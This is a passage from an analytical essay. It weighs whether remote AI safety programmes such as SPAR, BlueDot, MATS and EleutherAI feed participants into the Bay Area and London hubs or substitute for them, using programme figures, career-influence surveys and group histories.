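A quarter of BlueDot's more than 10,000 alumni would be over 2,500 people. If the rate held for all alumni and meant jobs in AI safety, BlueDot's graduates would make up much of the field. More likely, the term covers other kinds of work, such as the biosecurity jobs that one of the courses prepares people for, or the 25% comes from a smaller group of recent graduates. Some graduates may also have received one of BlueDot's career-change grants, which are worth $20,000 to $200,000 and could easily matter more than a few weeks of evening discussions.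 The claim is therefore poor evidence of how many people an online course brings into AI safety, and it does not show where they live.

### MATS fellows who could choose where to work

MATS reports the highest rate, telling applicants for summer 2026 that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In an earlier call for applications, it gave the same figure, but only for alumni who had graduated before 2025. It added that more than 200 of them were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other employers. All eight named employers except RAND have a base in the Bay Area or London.

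The 80% figure fits the idea of a feeder well, but it comes from a selective residential programme, so it can't be evidence of what SPAR or a forum does for someone taking part from home.

The 2024 extension is more useful because fellows who had finished the main phase could choose where to spend the next four months. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied. About 45% of those accepted worked from LISA in London, 11% from the FAR Labs office in Berkeley, and 45% remotely. All of them worked full-time on their research, and nobody dropped out. Three-quarters published something, counting forum posts and code.

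With funding, a mentor and a project already under way, almost half the fellows did full-time research outside the programme's two offices. They mostly gave visas or personal circumstances as the reason. Non-citizens could typically stay in the US for only three months at a time, but could get a visa for up to six months of independent research in London. This helps explain why so few chose Berkeley. Some remote fellows, though, already lived in the US and preferred to be elsewhere in the country.

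This is the clearest evidence for substitution in any of the programme records, but the fellows had already spent ten weeks in the main programme, so their contacts weren't made only online. The pattern is closer to the occasional visits that Asheim and colleagues' account would support. "Remote" also did not always mean far from a hub, since MATS notes that some remote fellows had access to shared Berkeley offices such as FAR Labs and Constellation. The London figure is just as imprecise, because 17% of those who had signed up for LISA spent little or no time there.

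Their outcomes are harder to trace, because only 18 of the 36 answered the follow-up about five months later. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three were unemployed. Six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were taking doctorates, which are among the easier kinds of research to do outside a hub. Most fellows had hoped for a job at a company that builds the most advanced models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to get such a job and did.

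MATS did not split these outcomes by where people had worked. If the remote fellows found jobs as often as the ones in London, that would suggest people can leave a hub after a short stay without harming their prospects. If the three unemployed fellows were all remote, it would suggest the opposite, though with 18 people neither result would prove much. There are signs that the remote fellows had a harder time. The changes MATS was considering included better support for them and more chances to meet people. In a separate survey of 16 fellows, most of whom were in London, between 30% and 50% worried about visas or geography. They mentioned the lack of openings outside the Bay Area, and the lack of local research communities and remote work in places such as India.

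### Why the rates don't multiply

Each of these figures comes from a different group of people and measures a different event, so together they do not show what share of people who start at BlueDot or SPAR end up at an office in Berkeley.

| Record | Who is in the count | What counts as moving on | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay | Current and former fellows of nine fellowships | Another fellowship | Whenever he checked the profile |
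| Arb Research | Participants in three online camps | A first publication on AI, without earlier research experience | Whenever Arb checked |
| Kairos | Everyone in any of its programmes | A full-time role at a core AI safety organisation | 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | Course graduates | An "impactful role" | Six months after the course |
| MATS | Alumni, in one version only those from before 2025 | Direct work in AI safety or security | Whenever MATS counted |

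A SPAR applicant's chance of a career in AI safety cannot be calculated by multiplying SPAR's admission rate (8%), the share of MATS fellows who had done an earlier fellowship (15%) and the share of MATS alumni who work in the field (80%). The product, about 1%, is meaningless, mainly because the calculation needs the share of SPAR mentees who later get into MATS, and the 15% is a share of MATS fellows instead.

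The share of MATS fellows with a link to SPAR can differ a lot from the share of SPAR mentees who go on to MATS. The 13 people with a direct link to SPAR make up 6% of Clay's 218 MATS fellows. If 1,000 people had been through SPAR by then, and all 13 had gone on to MATS afterwards, they would be 1.3% of SPAR's mentees. The 6% concerns where MATS finds people, while the 1.3% concerns what SPAR does for its participants. With 5,000 SPAR mentees, the 1.3% would fall to 0.3% and the 6% would not change.

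Even if the middle figure were right, the 80% could be too high or too low for people who had done a remote programme, because it is an average over everyone MATS admitted and most of them had never done one. The chain also leaves out people who go straight from SPAR to a job, for whom the remote programme may have worked best, since they didn't need another one.

The programmes' successes can't be added together either, because some people, like Joel, are counted more than once. Kairos's 80 full-time workers, BlueDot's graduates and MATS's alumni overlap, but nobody outside the organisations knows by how much. Three programmes could each report 80 placements even if only 100 different people had found jobs. None of these programmes has published the outcomes of the applicants it rejected, so even each programme's own rate doesn't show how many people would have found such work without it.

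### The missing record of where people live

No public dataset on these programmes seems to record where participants lived both before and after taking part. This is odd because application forms can ask for a city and many people list one on a professional profile. Without data on both locations, the same conversion rate can fit either hypothesis.

In the invented example below, a remote programme follows 100 people it admitted and 100 it narrowly rejected. All of them lived outside the hubs when they applied. The last two columns are alternative results for the people it admitted.

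| Two years after applying | Narrowly rejected | Admitted, if the programme is a feeder | Admitted, if it is a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| In AI safety, living in a hub | 12 | 22 | 6 |
| In AI safety, living elsewhere | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Not in AI safety | 80 | 70 | 70 |

In both versions the programme could announce that 30% of its alumni work in AI safety, and that this is 10 points more than among rejected applicants. But in one it adds 10 people to the hubs. In the other it takes 6 away and adds 16 researchers elsewhere. Most of the published records give something like the 30%, usually without the comparison group. (For simplicity, nobody in the example moves to a hub for other work. A real table would need a row for them.)

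Where participants lived before a programme matters as much as where they live afterwards. If a survey asked only for current city, a SPAR mentee who already lived in London when she applied, and still does, would look like evidence that remote programmes lead people to move to the hubs. Her employer doesn't establish where she lives, because she may be allowed to work from another city, such as Lisbon. The format of her programme doesn't establish it either, as the example of MATS fellows with desks at Constellation shows.

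The table would also need each person's hours and pay to separate good remote careers from hobbies. Two years is a reasonable interval, because many MATS fellows were still looking for work or living on grants after five months. Checking again later would be even better, since someone who works remotely for two years may then move for a promotion.

A study would need about 220 people in each group to reliably detect the difference between 12% and 22% in the example, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. A round of SPAR with 500 mentees might have that many who live outside the hubs. AI Safety Camp, with roughly 100 participants a year, would have to combine several years or pool its data with other programmes. Mentors review SPAR's applications, so there may be no single pass mark to compare people around. The nearest equivalent would be the runner-up for each project.

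Talent Commons, a database run by Kairos, could eventually hold the data. It lists programme participants and job applicants for organisations to search when hiring, and Kairos also wants it to be used to track what programmes achieve. Kairos is testing it with several organisations in the US. The database could include rejected applicants as well as admitted ones, as long as they consent, and anyone can leave at any time. But people who have given up on the field have little reason to stay in a recruitment database or report that they've moved, so somebody would have to look for them separately.

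## What people in the field say influenced them

Programme records show that some people went from an online course or project to a job, but not what persuaded them. To investigate this, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, surveyed 329 people in 2023. They all worked on preventing global catastrophes or seemed fairly likely to, and they included employees of AI companies and safety organisations. Respondents listed, in their own words, the four things that had most influenced their careers. Asya Bergal (2026), who works on the team that ran the survey, published the counts in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

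Several commonly named influences come from effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good and act on it. The EA Forum is its discussion site, EA Global and EAGx are its conferences, and 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation with roots in EA. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years. AGI Safety Fundamentals is the course that BlueDot grew out of.

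| Influence | People who named it | Share of the 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| EA Forum | 11 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals (online) | 5 | 2% |

The two forums and the online course received 28 mentions in total, about a third as many as university groups, which looks like a poor result for online participation.

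But much of the online influence is counted in other rows. Yudkowsky published much of his work on LessWrong, so someone who read it there could have named either him or the site. His writing, Scott Alexander's blog (9 mentions) and Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes* (5) bring the online total to 79, almost as many as university groups. 80,000 Hours would add another 66, since most people know it through its website, podcast or career calls. Respondents therefore often named things they had read online, but seldom named an online group or course they had taken part in. This counts against the substitution hypothesis, because reading a blog can't replace an office, though a good online group might.

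### How far to trust the counts

Bergal warns that the sample was ad hoc. Her team found some respondents through organisations that recruit and train people for the field, which makes those organisations likely to appear in the answers. Respondents also knew that the survey came from Coefficient Giving, which funds many of the projects on the list, and 60% of them named at least one project that Bergal's team was funding. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses the survey as evidence that recruiting and training people works. 80,000 Hours is one of the team's largest grantees and was the second most common answer in the survey.

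The answers also mostly reflect what happened to people between 2020 and 2022, before SPAR reached its present size and BlueDot began offering monthly courses. Even MATS, a resident programme, received only 6 mentions, one more than the online course. Both were at most about two years old then, so their low counts are probably due more to their age than their format. Bergal adds that many people used to come to AI safety through effective altruism, but more now encounter it directly. A survey today might well have fewer mentions of EA conferences and more of remote programmes.

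Bergal's team ran a similar survey in 2020, with 217 respondents, and published much more about its methods. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes it as invitation-only and mostly a record of success stories. People who read LessWrong for two years, tried a project and gave up would not have been invited. Neither survey can therefore show how often people take part online without entering the field, or whether those who couldn't move to a hub were more likely to drop out.

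The order of the answers also depended on the question. Local and student EA groups came first or tied for first when respondents in 2020 had to think of influences themselves, but fourth or seventh, depending on the measure, when they judged a list of 34. LessWrong was near the top on some measures and far lower on others. Open Philanthropy looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves by choosing from the list an influence they had left out of their own top four over one they had included.

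### Coming first and ranking low

Joel, the invented programmer from Manila, would probably name his SPAR mentor and MATS if asked for his four main influences. He might well leave out LessWrong, although he started there and heard about everything else because of it. The survey question was about importance, and by the time people answer it, they have usually had stronger experiences than reading a forum.

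In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy found that in only 79 of the 217 cases (36%) had a personal contact, such as a friend, played any part in introducing someone to effective altruism or related ideas. The rest had come across the ideas on their own, for example through a website, a book or a philosophy class. Written works nevertheless received only about 15% of the credit when Rose counted just the few largest influences on each person. Direct contact with particular people received about 30%, organisations 40%, and groups and discussion platforms 10%. The comparison is loose, because credit for the 80,000 Hours website would go to organisations even if someone had found it on their own.

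A count of top influences also favours things that affect a few people deeply. Another part of the 2020 survey gave an influence 1 point for each respondent it had slightly helped, 3 for each it had helped and 10 for each it had helped a lot. Under that scoring, a forum that slightly helps 300 people and a workshop that helps 30 people a lot would both receive 300 points. In a count of top-four influences, the workshop might receive 30 mentions and the forum none.

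One argument for counting only the big effects is that people tend to see significance in minor events when they tell their life stories. Rose mentions this argument without fully accepting it. If it's right, the low count for forums is close to the truth. But a forum that has a small effect on each reader can still matter a good deal to the field if it has enough readers.

BlueDot's courses may have had a small influence on many people. According to 80,000 Hours, they have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in AI safety. But 80,000 Hours illustrates the courses' effect by supposing that they made each of those nearly 1,000 people only about 10% more likely to join the field. If that is roughly right, most of them would have no reason to list the course among their top four influences.

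A low rank therefore doesn't mean the online stage was unnecessary. It may mean that something else could easily have replaced it, as when a student who missed a blog post would have heard the same argument from a friend a month later. That is quite likely in Oxford, but in a city where nobody else has heard of AI safety, the blog post may be the only way in. University groups, the top answer in 2023, are spread very unevenly. Rose found in 2020 that those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the reported impact of all groups.

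### Three careers

Bergal also published nine career accounts from people she thinks are doing valuable work. She says she cherry-picked them to some extent. For most, she used the AI model Claude to summarise what the person had told her, then added the person's own words about what had mattered most.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, read LessWrong at school in Australia. He also read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published online. But he didn't expect advanced AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020. During his physics doctorate he helped run the EA group at the University of Queensland. He took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes and joined the pilot of MATS, which included an online reading group. In 2022 he went to Icecone, a workshop in Berkeley,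 and did the research phase of MATS there. During that phase he sent one of the organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and he has helped lead it since late 2022.

Kidd's ranking of these influences differs from the order in which they happened. He puts the university group first and a book, *The Precipice* by Toby Ord, second. Icecone is third because it "brought me over from Australia" and introduced him to experts and funders. The Harry Potter novel, which led him to LessWrong, is fourth. The online reading group, which he says enabled him to do the research phase in Berkeley, is fifth. The online course isn't on his list. He therefore credits one online activity with helping him towards a hub, but gives more weight to the people he met in Brisbane and Berkeley.

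Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found LessWrong through the same novel at 14. He went to a summer camp for teenagers at 17 or 18 and made friends in the EA group at Cambridge, but was still fairly sure he would go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours convinced him that he could try AI safety without committing his life to it, and put him in touch with people in the field. He nearly accepted a job at a trading firm, but did three research internships in a row instead. One was with a group in Berkeley, which he did remotely with an eight-hour time difference. He calls it "a bit of a mess", partly for that reason and partly because the work didn't suit him. Anthropic then offered him a job.

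Nanda had therefore known about LessWrong for years without planning to work on its main subject. A series of conversations and internships changed his plans, and at least one of the internships was online.

Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours before university while searching the internet for careers advice. Friends in the Oxford EA group argued with Brewer about AI safety, and someone there suggested the ERA fellowship. Brewer then did the GovAI fellowship and found it even more useful, mainly because of the people there. Brewer guesses that without the Oxford friends, it would have taken about six months longer to start taking AI safety seriously. If so, their effect was on timing, as BlueDot's founders suspected of their own early course.

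Kidd, Nanda and Brewer started online, then joined a group at their own university, and only later went to an AI safety programme or job elsewhere. In the university group, they could make friends who cared about AI safety without having to move. Joel had no such group in Manila, so he would have had to find such friends through a Slack channel.

Seven of the nine accounts mention a workshop, fellowship or group of contacts in the Bay Area. Rachel Weinberg, who founded a conference called The Curve, says she probably wouldn't have felt qualified to do so if she hadn't lived there. None of the nine describes a career built from home. But a funder who picks people with visibly successful careers will mostly pick people other funders and employers have met. Someone doing good research on a small grant in Nairobi is easier to overlook, so the absence of such people is only weak evidence that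 they are rare.

### Whether meeting in person makes the difference

Bergal speculates from accounts like these that events and programmes often lead people to seriously consider a career change when they had previously engaged with the subject in an "abstract or detached way", perhaps online. She thinks this is especially true of in-person events and programmes where participants are at a similar career stage. Kairos believes something similar about its own short workshops.

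Max Nadeau, who had found the AI safety community at Harvard, was invited to a retreat in the Bay Area in 2022 and expected to stay for three days. He met someone there who offered him a job teaching at a bootcamp, stayed for six weeks, and later became an intern at Redwood Research. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI, joined an online student summit in 2020 after a friend found it. He says that after Icecone, two years later, he felt he should do something about AI risk with his life.

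Bergal's and Kairos's opinions are not independent, however. Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million to Kairos over two years, and Kairos thanks Bergal and her team for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. Both organisations also fund or run in-person events. But Kairos also runs SPAR, so it has no obvious reason to disparage remote work. Its team is remote-first and meets for retreats three times a year, which suggests its managers think people can do the daily work from home once they have decided to do it.

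The workshops' effect is also hard to judge because of their timing. Kairos took over its workshop series early in 2026, in a year when interest in AI safety rose sharply. It now thinks the most promising people in its programmes start doing useful work within five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years, and attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency. Many people who attended a workshop this summer would therefore have changed careers soon afterwards even without it. Organisers also try to invite people who seem close to switching.

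Even if the workshops work, meeting in person may not be the reason. Floyd was struck by how much the organisers of Icecone spent on each participant, which he took as a sign that they thought he in particular should work on the problem. But he also says an early call with the philosopher Will MacAskill made him feel he had something to contribute. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, says a personal grant left him with "no excuse anymore", partly because somebody had been willing to bet money on him. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, remembers Harvard students who kept reminding him to apply for things.

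In all four experiences, somebody credible took an interest in one person. An organiser can show that interest by flying someone to Berkeley for a week, or through a grant, a call or a few persistent emails. A good SPAR mentor could provide most of this over video if personal attention is the main influence. But remote programmes are unlikely to have the same effect if it depends on sharing meals for a week with thirty people who are all wondering whether to quit their jobs.

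Kairos could test fairly cheaply whether its workshops lead more people to switch to full-time work. It has hundreds of SPAR mentees and planned about 180 workshop places between June and November 2026. It could invite a random selection of the suitable mentees to a workshop and give the others a few one-to-one calls with senior researchers. About 100 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 25% in the share who switch.

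### People who preferred to stay remote

Some participants in remote programmes see no need to meet in person. In 2022 Charlie Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed participants and mentors from AI Safety Camp. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), he reports that he had expected people to care whether the camp was remote or in person, but they didn't. They tended to think they would prefer the remote version, though they hadn't tried both. Because the remote version was also cheaper and easier to organise, he took this as a strong point in favour of doing group projects online.

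Steiner doesn't say how many people he interviewed, and people who dislike remote work are less likely to apply to a remote camp. He thought the preference for remote work might be specific to machine learning, where much of the work is on a computer anyway. The camp's coordinator replied in the comments that conceptual research in a group may go better with chance conversations and flip charts at a retreat. The organisers were then preparing a roughly two-month in-person edition in Europe.

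The interviewees preferred a remote project, but they may still have wanted to move to a hub such as London for work. Steiner concluded that the camp was mainly useful for helping participants find out whether research suited them (35% of its value, by his rough estimate) and show their ability to future employers and collaborators (30%), both of which are good preparation for a job elsewhere.

But one of Steiner's findings counts against Bergal's conjecture. He thought that taking part had, on average, made alignment research feel "more real" to people and left them more convinced that they could contribute. Bergal attributes much the same change especially to in-person events, but these participants seem to have got it from an online camp. They were not complete beginners, as they had typically thought about AI alignment for one to three years beforehand. Steiner adds that it's hard to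 separate the camp's effect from participants' already growing involvement, which is equally true of people who go to workshops.

The comments also include one from a kind of participant missing from Bergal's nine accounts, a 61-year-old writer who joined the camp to learn about alignment and meet people in the field. He says that both worked very well. He made friends who he thought would stay in touch, and planned to use what he had learnt in his next novel. He would probably never have moved to Berkeley, but the camp brought in someone who could contribute from where he was.

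### Surveys that asked about place

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, regularly surveys people involved in effective altruism. Many of them don't work on AI, so the results are only a rough guide to people in AI safety. In the *EA Survey 2019*, many respondents said that living too far from other members or from EA organisations kept them from becoming more involved. When asked how they would like to be more involved, about 43% chose local events and 44% chose socialising with other members. Most of the cities with many members were expensive to live in.

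Those answers show that respondents wanted company, which a local group could provide as well as a hub could. The answers also predate the pandemic and most of today's remote programmes, so respondents may have had few good online alternatives in mind.

The *EA Survey 2024* was the first in the series to compare people's countries of origin with where they live now. It found large flows into the United States and the United Kingdom, but Switzerland had by far the highest share of respondents from another country, at 62%. London had the most respondents of any city (6.7%), followed by the Bay Area (5.7%), and most respondents lived outside the major hubs.

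Many people can evidently belong to a movement without living near its main offices, but belonging may only mean donating or reading a newsletter. Migration figures between countries are also hard to interpret, because they include people who moved as children or to study and leave out moves within a country, such as from Manchester to London. No published survey seems to have asked people in AI safety whether they moved for the work, or whether their online activity affected the decision.

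## Online groups that led to offices in the hubs

Members of a few online groups have published their own histories, and some explain why they left or stayed. EleutherAI's history is the most detailed, partly because much of the group's activity took place in public chat channels.

### A Discord server and a London company

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had just announced. The early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, as some of them recall in *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper about doing research in public. They worked on the models outside their day jobs. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, provided the hardware, and in February 2022 the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest language model anyone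 could freely download.

Several of EleutherAI's leaders left at about the same time. Leahy and Black started Conjecture, an alignment company in London, with Gabriel Alfour. Conjecture launched publicly in April 2022 with venture capital, and most of its founders and early staff were EleutherAI alumni (Conjecture, 2022). It began with eight people in a cramped shared office and grew to 18. Gao and another member, Ben Wang, joined OpenAI. Stability AI, which makes image generators, hired most of the people who had worked on turning text into images.

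Pay was the main reason they gave. EleutherAI's account of these years says that Leahy couldn't get volunteers to do the boring parts of a project and wanted a more structured organisation for the harder problems. He also wanted to keep potentially dangerous findings private, which is difficult on a server anyone can join. In a farewell statement that EleutherAI published, he credits the group with giving him "the skills and friendships" he needed for his next step. Learning and contacts are two of the ways online work can lead to a move.

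Each departure made the next more likely. According to EleutherAI, people wanted to be where the activity was, so those who remained joined other groups' projects, which left even less to do on the server. Economists describe cities losing people in much the same way, but some of the projects that drew people away from EleutherAI were also online, including BigScience, a large open collaboration that two of its most active members joined.

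The Discord server was clearly a route into the London hub, since it supplied most of the first staff of a company there. But its members didn't give the difficulty of doing research at a distance as a reason, and a fully remote company could have paid people, given them structure and kept secrets. EleutherAI's history doesn't explain why Leahy and Black chose London, or where they and the others had lived before, so some of the new employees may not have moved far.

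Some who left stayed in touch online. Gao kept discussing alignment on the server after he joined OpenAI, and Leahy joined the board when EleutherAI became a nonprofit. But so many alignment researchers had gone to Conjecture and OpenAI that for a while the group could do little alignment work apart from interpretability.

### From LessWrong to Berkeley

LessWrong's move to the Bay Area took longer and involved many more people. The forum began around 2009, and many of its regular readers call themselves rationalists. Some settled in Berkeley, near two nonprofits with close ties to the forum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, works on alignment, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops on reasoning.

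In *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020), a MIRI employee estimated that at least 400 rationalists lived in the Bay Area before the pandemic. The employee counted about 38 shared houses, then assumed that each held five people and that about half the community lived in such houses, which gives a total of 380. Nearly 300 tickets were sold for one winter party in 2019, so the true number was probably higher.

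People gave different reasons for going. Oliver Habryka, who now leads LessWrong, moved because MIRI and CFAR were there. Raymond Arnold wrote in 2017 that he was driving across the country to join them because, whenever he visited, people talked as if trying to save the world were normal. A group from Melbourne left their successful local community because they thought they could do more about existential risk in Berkeley.

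Arnold was commenting on an argument that had begun that August with *The Craft is Not The Community* (Constantin, 2017), which distinguished groups that exist to look after their own members from organisations with a job to do. Constantin thought the Berkeley rationalists were good at looking after each other and bad at projects for the outside world. Zvi Mowshowitz (2017), in *What is Rationalist Berkley's Community Culture*, replied from New York that many of the ablest people were leaving other cities for Berkeley, and that they saw their old groups as feeders for it. *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (2018), by an organiser in Vancouver, took up the subject again with accounts from several cities, many of them complaints from groups that had lost members.

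The exchange supports the idea that people came to Berkeley through other groups, but these were mostly local groups that met in person. A typical reader found LessWrong online, went to a meetup in a city such as Seattle or Melbourne, perhaps attended a CFAR workshop, and only then moved to Berkeley. The forum led people to their first meetup, but it's hard to say how much it contributed to their move.

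Visas also affected who could go, and the organiser thought they were probably the biggest reason Vancouver lost fewer people than American cities did. Some of the organiser's friends spent several months in the Bay Area in 2013 and came home enthusiastic, and the group was then miserable for years because it was too difficult for them all to move. They read the same forum as the people in Seattle and apparently also wanted to move.

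Four years later, in *Changes in Community Dynamics* (2022), the organiser had changed their mind about much of this. They now thought that effective altruism was responsible for most of the moves and drew people from many more countries. They accepted that spreading out would be better in principle, but thought AI work was too urgent and the companies too concentrated in the Bay Area for a reorganisation to be worth the trouble. The organiser hadn't run a rationalist group for several years by then, so this was an outsider's impression.

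The hub also helped keep the forum alive. LessWrong had declined badly by the mid-2010s, and Habryka thinks he would probably never have started the new version, LessWrong 2.0, if he hadn't known another user, Vaniver, socially. But in a comment on *Location Discussion Takeaways*, someone who had worked on the revival said they laid the groundwork for it while living in Austin. The dilemma, as summarized in the same discussion, is that concentrating people in a hub helps them get work done, but recruitment works better with a healthy group near every major university.

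### MIRI's search for somewhere else

The pandemic was a rough test of whether the Berkeley group needed to be in Berkeley. *The rationalist community's location problem* (2020), by the MIRI employee, reports that most of the shared houses the employee knew of had moved or dissolved and that their former residents were scattered around the world. It describes this as a rare chance to move the hub. Readers proposed Austin, Phoenix, Salt Lake City and an empty corner of Wyoming. Most of them wanted to decide where the hub should be rather than whether they needed one, although they had just spent six months working remotely.

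MIRI was also considering a move, at first to the Toronto area or rural New Hampshire. The employee and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to New Hampshire, so the employee recommended staying in the Bay Area.

In *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*, Bensinger (2021) announced on 8 May that MIRI would very probably move and might choose a place within six weeks. MIRI mainly wanted a place where researchers could think unusually clearly. It was looking for a quiet campus close to nature but within driving distance of a city, with at least 20 acres and preferably more than 50. After hundreds of hours of searching, MIRI had two favourites. One was near Bellingham, a town of 90,000 in Washington State where homes cost about 40% as much per square foot as in Berkeley. The other was near Peekskill,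 a small town on the Hudson a little over an hour from New York by train.

Commenters worried mainly about hiring. Asya Bergal, who later published the survey of career influences, thought both towns were too far from a major city, which could seriously hamper recruitment. Another commenter expected people with working partners to be the most reluctant to move, because it's easier to find two jobs in a big city. Former residents of New York's outer suburbs added that if the trip to Grand Central takes an hour, the whole trip takes two.

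By 28 June MIRI had decided to stay. Blake Borgeson, the board member who led the search, explained in an update to Bensinger's post that MIRI had become less certain of its overall strategy. It didn't want to commit heavily up front based on a guess about what it would look like in two or five years. The two favourite locations had also become less appealing. Bellingham seemed isolated and dark in winter, and the area around Peekskill has some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country.

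Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, later cited this on the Effective Altruism Forum as evidence that it is very hard to change where people expect to find each other. He thought few others could do it if MIRI couldn't. He also wished he had moved to London and San Francisco sooner.

Jones claims more than Borgeson's explanation supports. Borgeson's main reason counts against any expensive move at a time of uncertainty, and would have kept MIRI in Bellingham just as well if MIRI had started there. It shows the inertia of an established office more than the attraction of Berkeley. MIRI's attempt to move everyone to one new place ended with a plan to put less emphasis on its Berkeley base over the following year, and it expected some staff to live and work elsewhere.

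### An online school with offices in two hubs

BlueDot Impact moved from Cambridge to London and then to San Francisco as its online courses grew. Its first AI safety course in 2022 had 400 participants, and BlueDot Impact says it trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. It now has 20 staff, mostly in San Francisco and London, and plans to have 50 within a year.

BlueDot doesn't give reasons for the moves in its published timeline. Teaching its students didn't require them, since someone in Nairobi takes the same evening class wherever the teachers live. BlueDot may want to be near funders, potential staff and employers who could hire its graduates. Its in-person programmes may be another reason, and one of its staff has the title of interim head of campus.

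BlueDot's 2026 move to San Francisco coincided with a large increase in funding. It has raised $71 million in total, including $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025. If those two figures are complete, most of the remaining $41 million probably arrived in 2026. Donors may have given more because BlueDot was moving closer to the AI companies, or BlueDot may have moved because it could now afford San Francisco.

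### Research that stayed on the server

EleutherAI nearly ended in mid-2022, and its members sometimes wondered whether it already had. Stella Biderman, one of the remaining leaders, agreed with Leahy that the problem was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. She had offers from companies that build language models, but spent the summer planning how to turn EleutherAI into a nonprofit research institute.

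Biderman kept the work on Discord. She thought people came to the server because they could watch researchers at work, so she tried to restart open research there. She opened a public channel for her project Pythia, a set of language models for studying how models change during training. She also persuaded two other people to run projects on the server. With support from Stability AI, which had hired many of EleutherAI's members, she helped past and present contributors find funding to do the work as a part-time job.

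By early 2023 nearly a dozen people were writing papers on interpretability at EleutherAI. One was Nora Belrose, who had joined after a friend told her about the research in Biderman's channel. She took over the "tuned lens", a method for reading a model's provisional predictions at each layer. Work on it had stalled when one of its inventors started a company. Belrose says she couldn't have done her work without EleutherAI's computing power and volunteers.

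EleutherAI's 15 full- and part-time staff still work with a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators, mainly through the public server. The group has produced more than 200 papers. Its safety researchers develop safeguards that still work after someone retrains a freely available model. They also study deception and whether models can detect that they are being tested.

EleutherAI is the best current example of a substitute for an office in Berkeley or London, because its staff can do paid safety research without belonging to one, though some of them may live in a hub anyway. It's less open to beginners than it sounds, since it asks people who are still learning about AI research mainly to observe. Beginners can apply instead to its mentored summer programme.

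AI Safety Camp also still runs online, but it supports projects for only a few months at a time and doesn't employ its participants. Those who want to continue their research afterwards need a grant, an employer or enough free time.

### Money, computing power, size and secrecy

| Group | Money | Computing power | Size | Main work | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, 2020 to early 2022 | Mostly unpaid volunteers | A lot, donated | An open server | Building open language models | Online |
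| Conjecture, 2022 | Venture capital | Enough to train and run models | 8 staff, then 18 | Alignment research, some of it private | London |
| MIRI, 2021 | Donations and grants | Little for its theoretical work | A small institute | Alignment theory | Berkeley |
| BlueDot Impact, 2026 | $71 million raised to date | Little | 20 staff | Courses and grants | San Francisco and London |
| EleutherAI, 2026 | Donations and grants | A lot for some projects | 15 staff, plus volunteers | Open models, interpretability, safeguards | Online |
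| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | Donations | Depends on the project | 27 public projects | Short research projects | Online |

These cases don't support the idea that people who need expensive hardware have to work near it. EleutherAI's volunteers trained a model with 20 billion parameters on a cluster they reached over the internet, while MIRI and BlueDot, which needed far less hardware, had offices in the hubs. Somebody still has to pay for the hardware, however. EleutherAI depended on CoreWeave, and a global chip shortage delayed its biggest model for months.

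Whether people stayed with a group depended more on money than on where they lived. EleutherAI lost its leaders when it couldn't pay them and recovered once it could pay some contributors, without opening an office. This suggests that funders could keep more research dispersed by paying people who already do it from home. It's only one case, though, and Biderman's determination to keep the group going may have mattered as much as the grants.

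Size alone also doesn't explain why some groups opened offices in the hubs and others didn't, since EleutherAI has almost as many staff as BlueDot has, or as Conjecture had in its first year. Plans for growth might explain the difference. BlueDot wants to more than double its staff in a year, and Bergal objected to Bellingham because MIRI would struggle to hire there. A group that adds one or two people a year can find them among its own volunteers.

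Secrecy may be the most important difference in the type of research. EleutherAI benefits from letting strangers watch because some become contributors, as Belrose did. Leahy wanted to withhold some results, which is much easier at a private company. If safety research becomes more secretive as AI systems become more dangerous, newcomers may find less of it to join from a public server. But private work doesn't have to take place in London, and the table's six rows are too few to separate the effect of secrecy from that of money or the founders' preferences.

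### Whose history gets written

Case histories like these can show that a route exists and how people took it. Some volunteers on a Discord server went on to staff a London company, and others built a research institute on the same server. But the histories don't record how many people could have taken each route, so they can't show how common either one is. EleutherAI names the members who left for Conjecture and OpenAI, but not the hundreds who may have read the channels for a year and gone back to their jobs.

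They are also histories of groups that lasted, since a Discord group that published one paper and broke up has nobody to write its retrospective. Among the groups that lasted, those with an office in a hub are easier to find because they have staff to write announcements, they hire publicly, and people at other organisations know them. People in Berkeley have written at length about whether to leave, but someone who has read LessWrong in Warsaw since 2012 and never considered moving has little reason to write about it.

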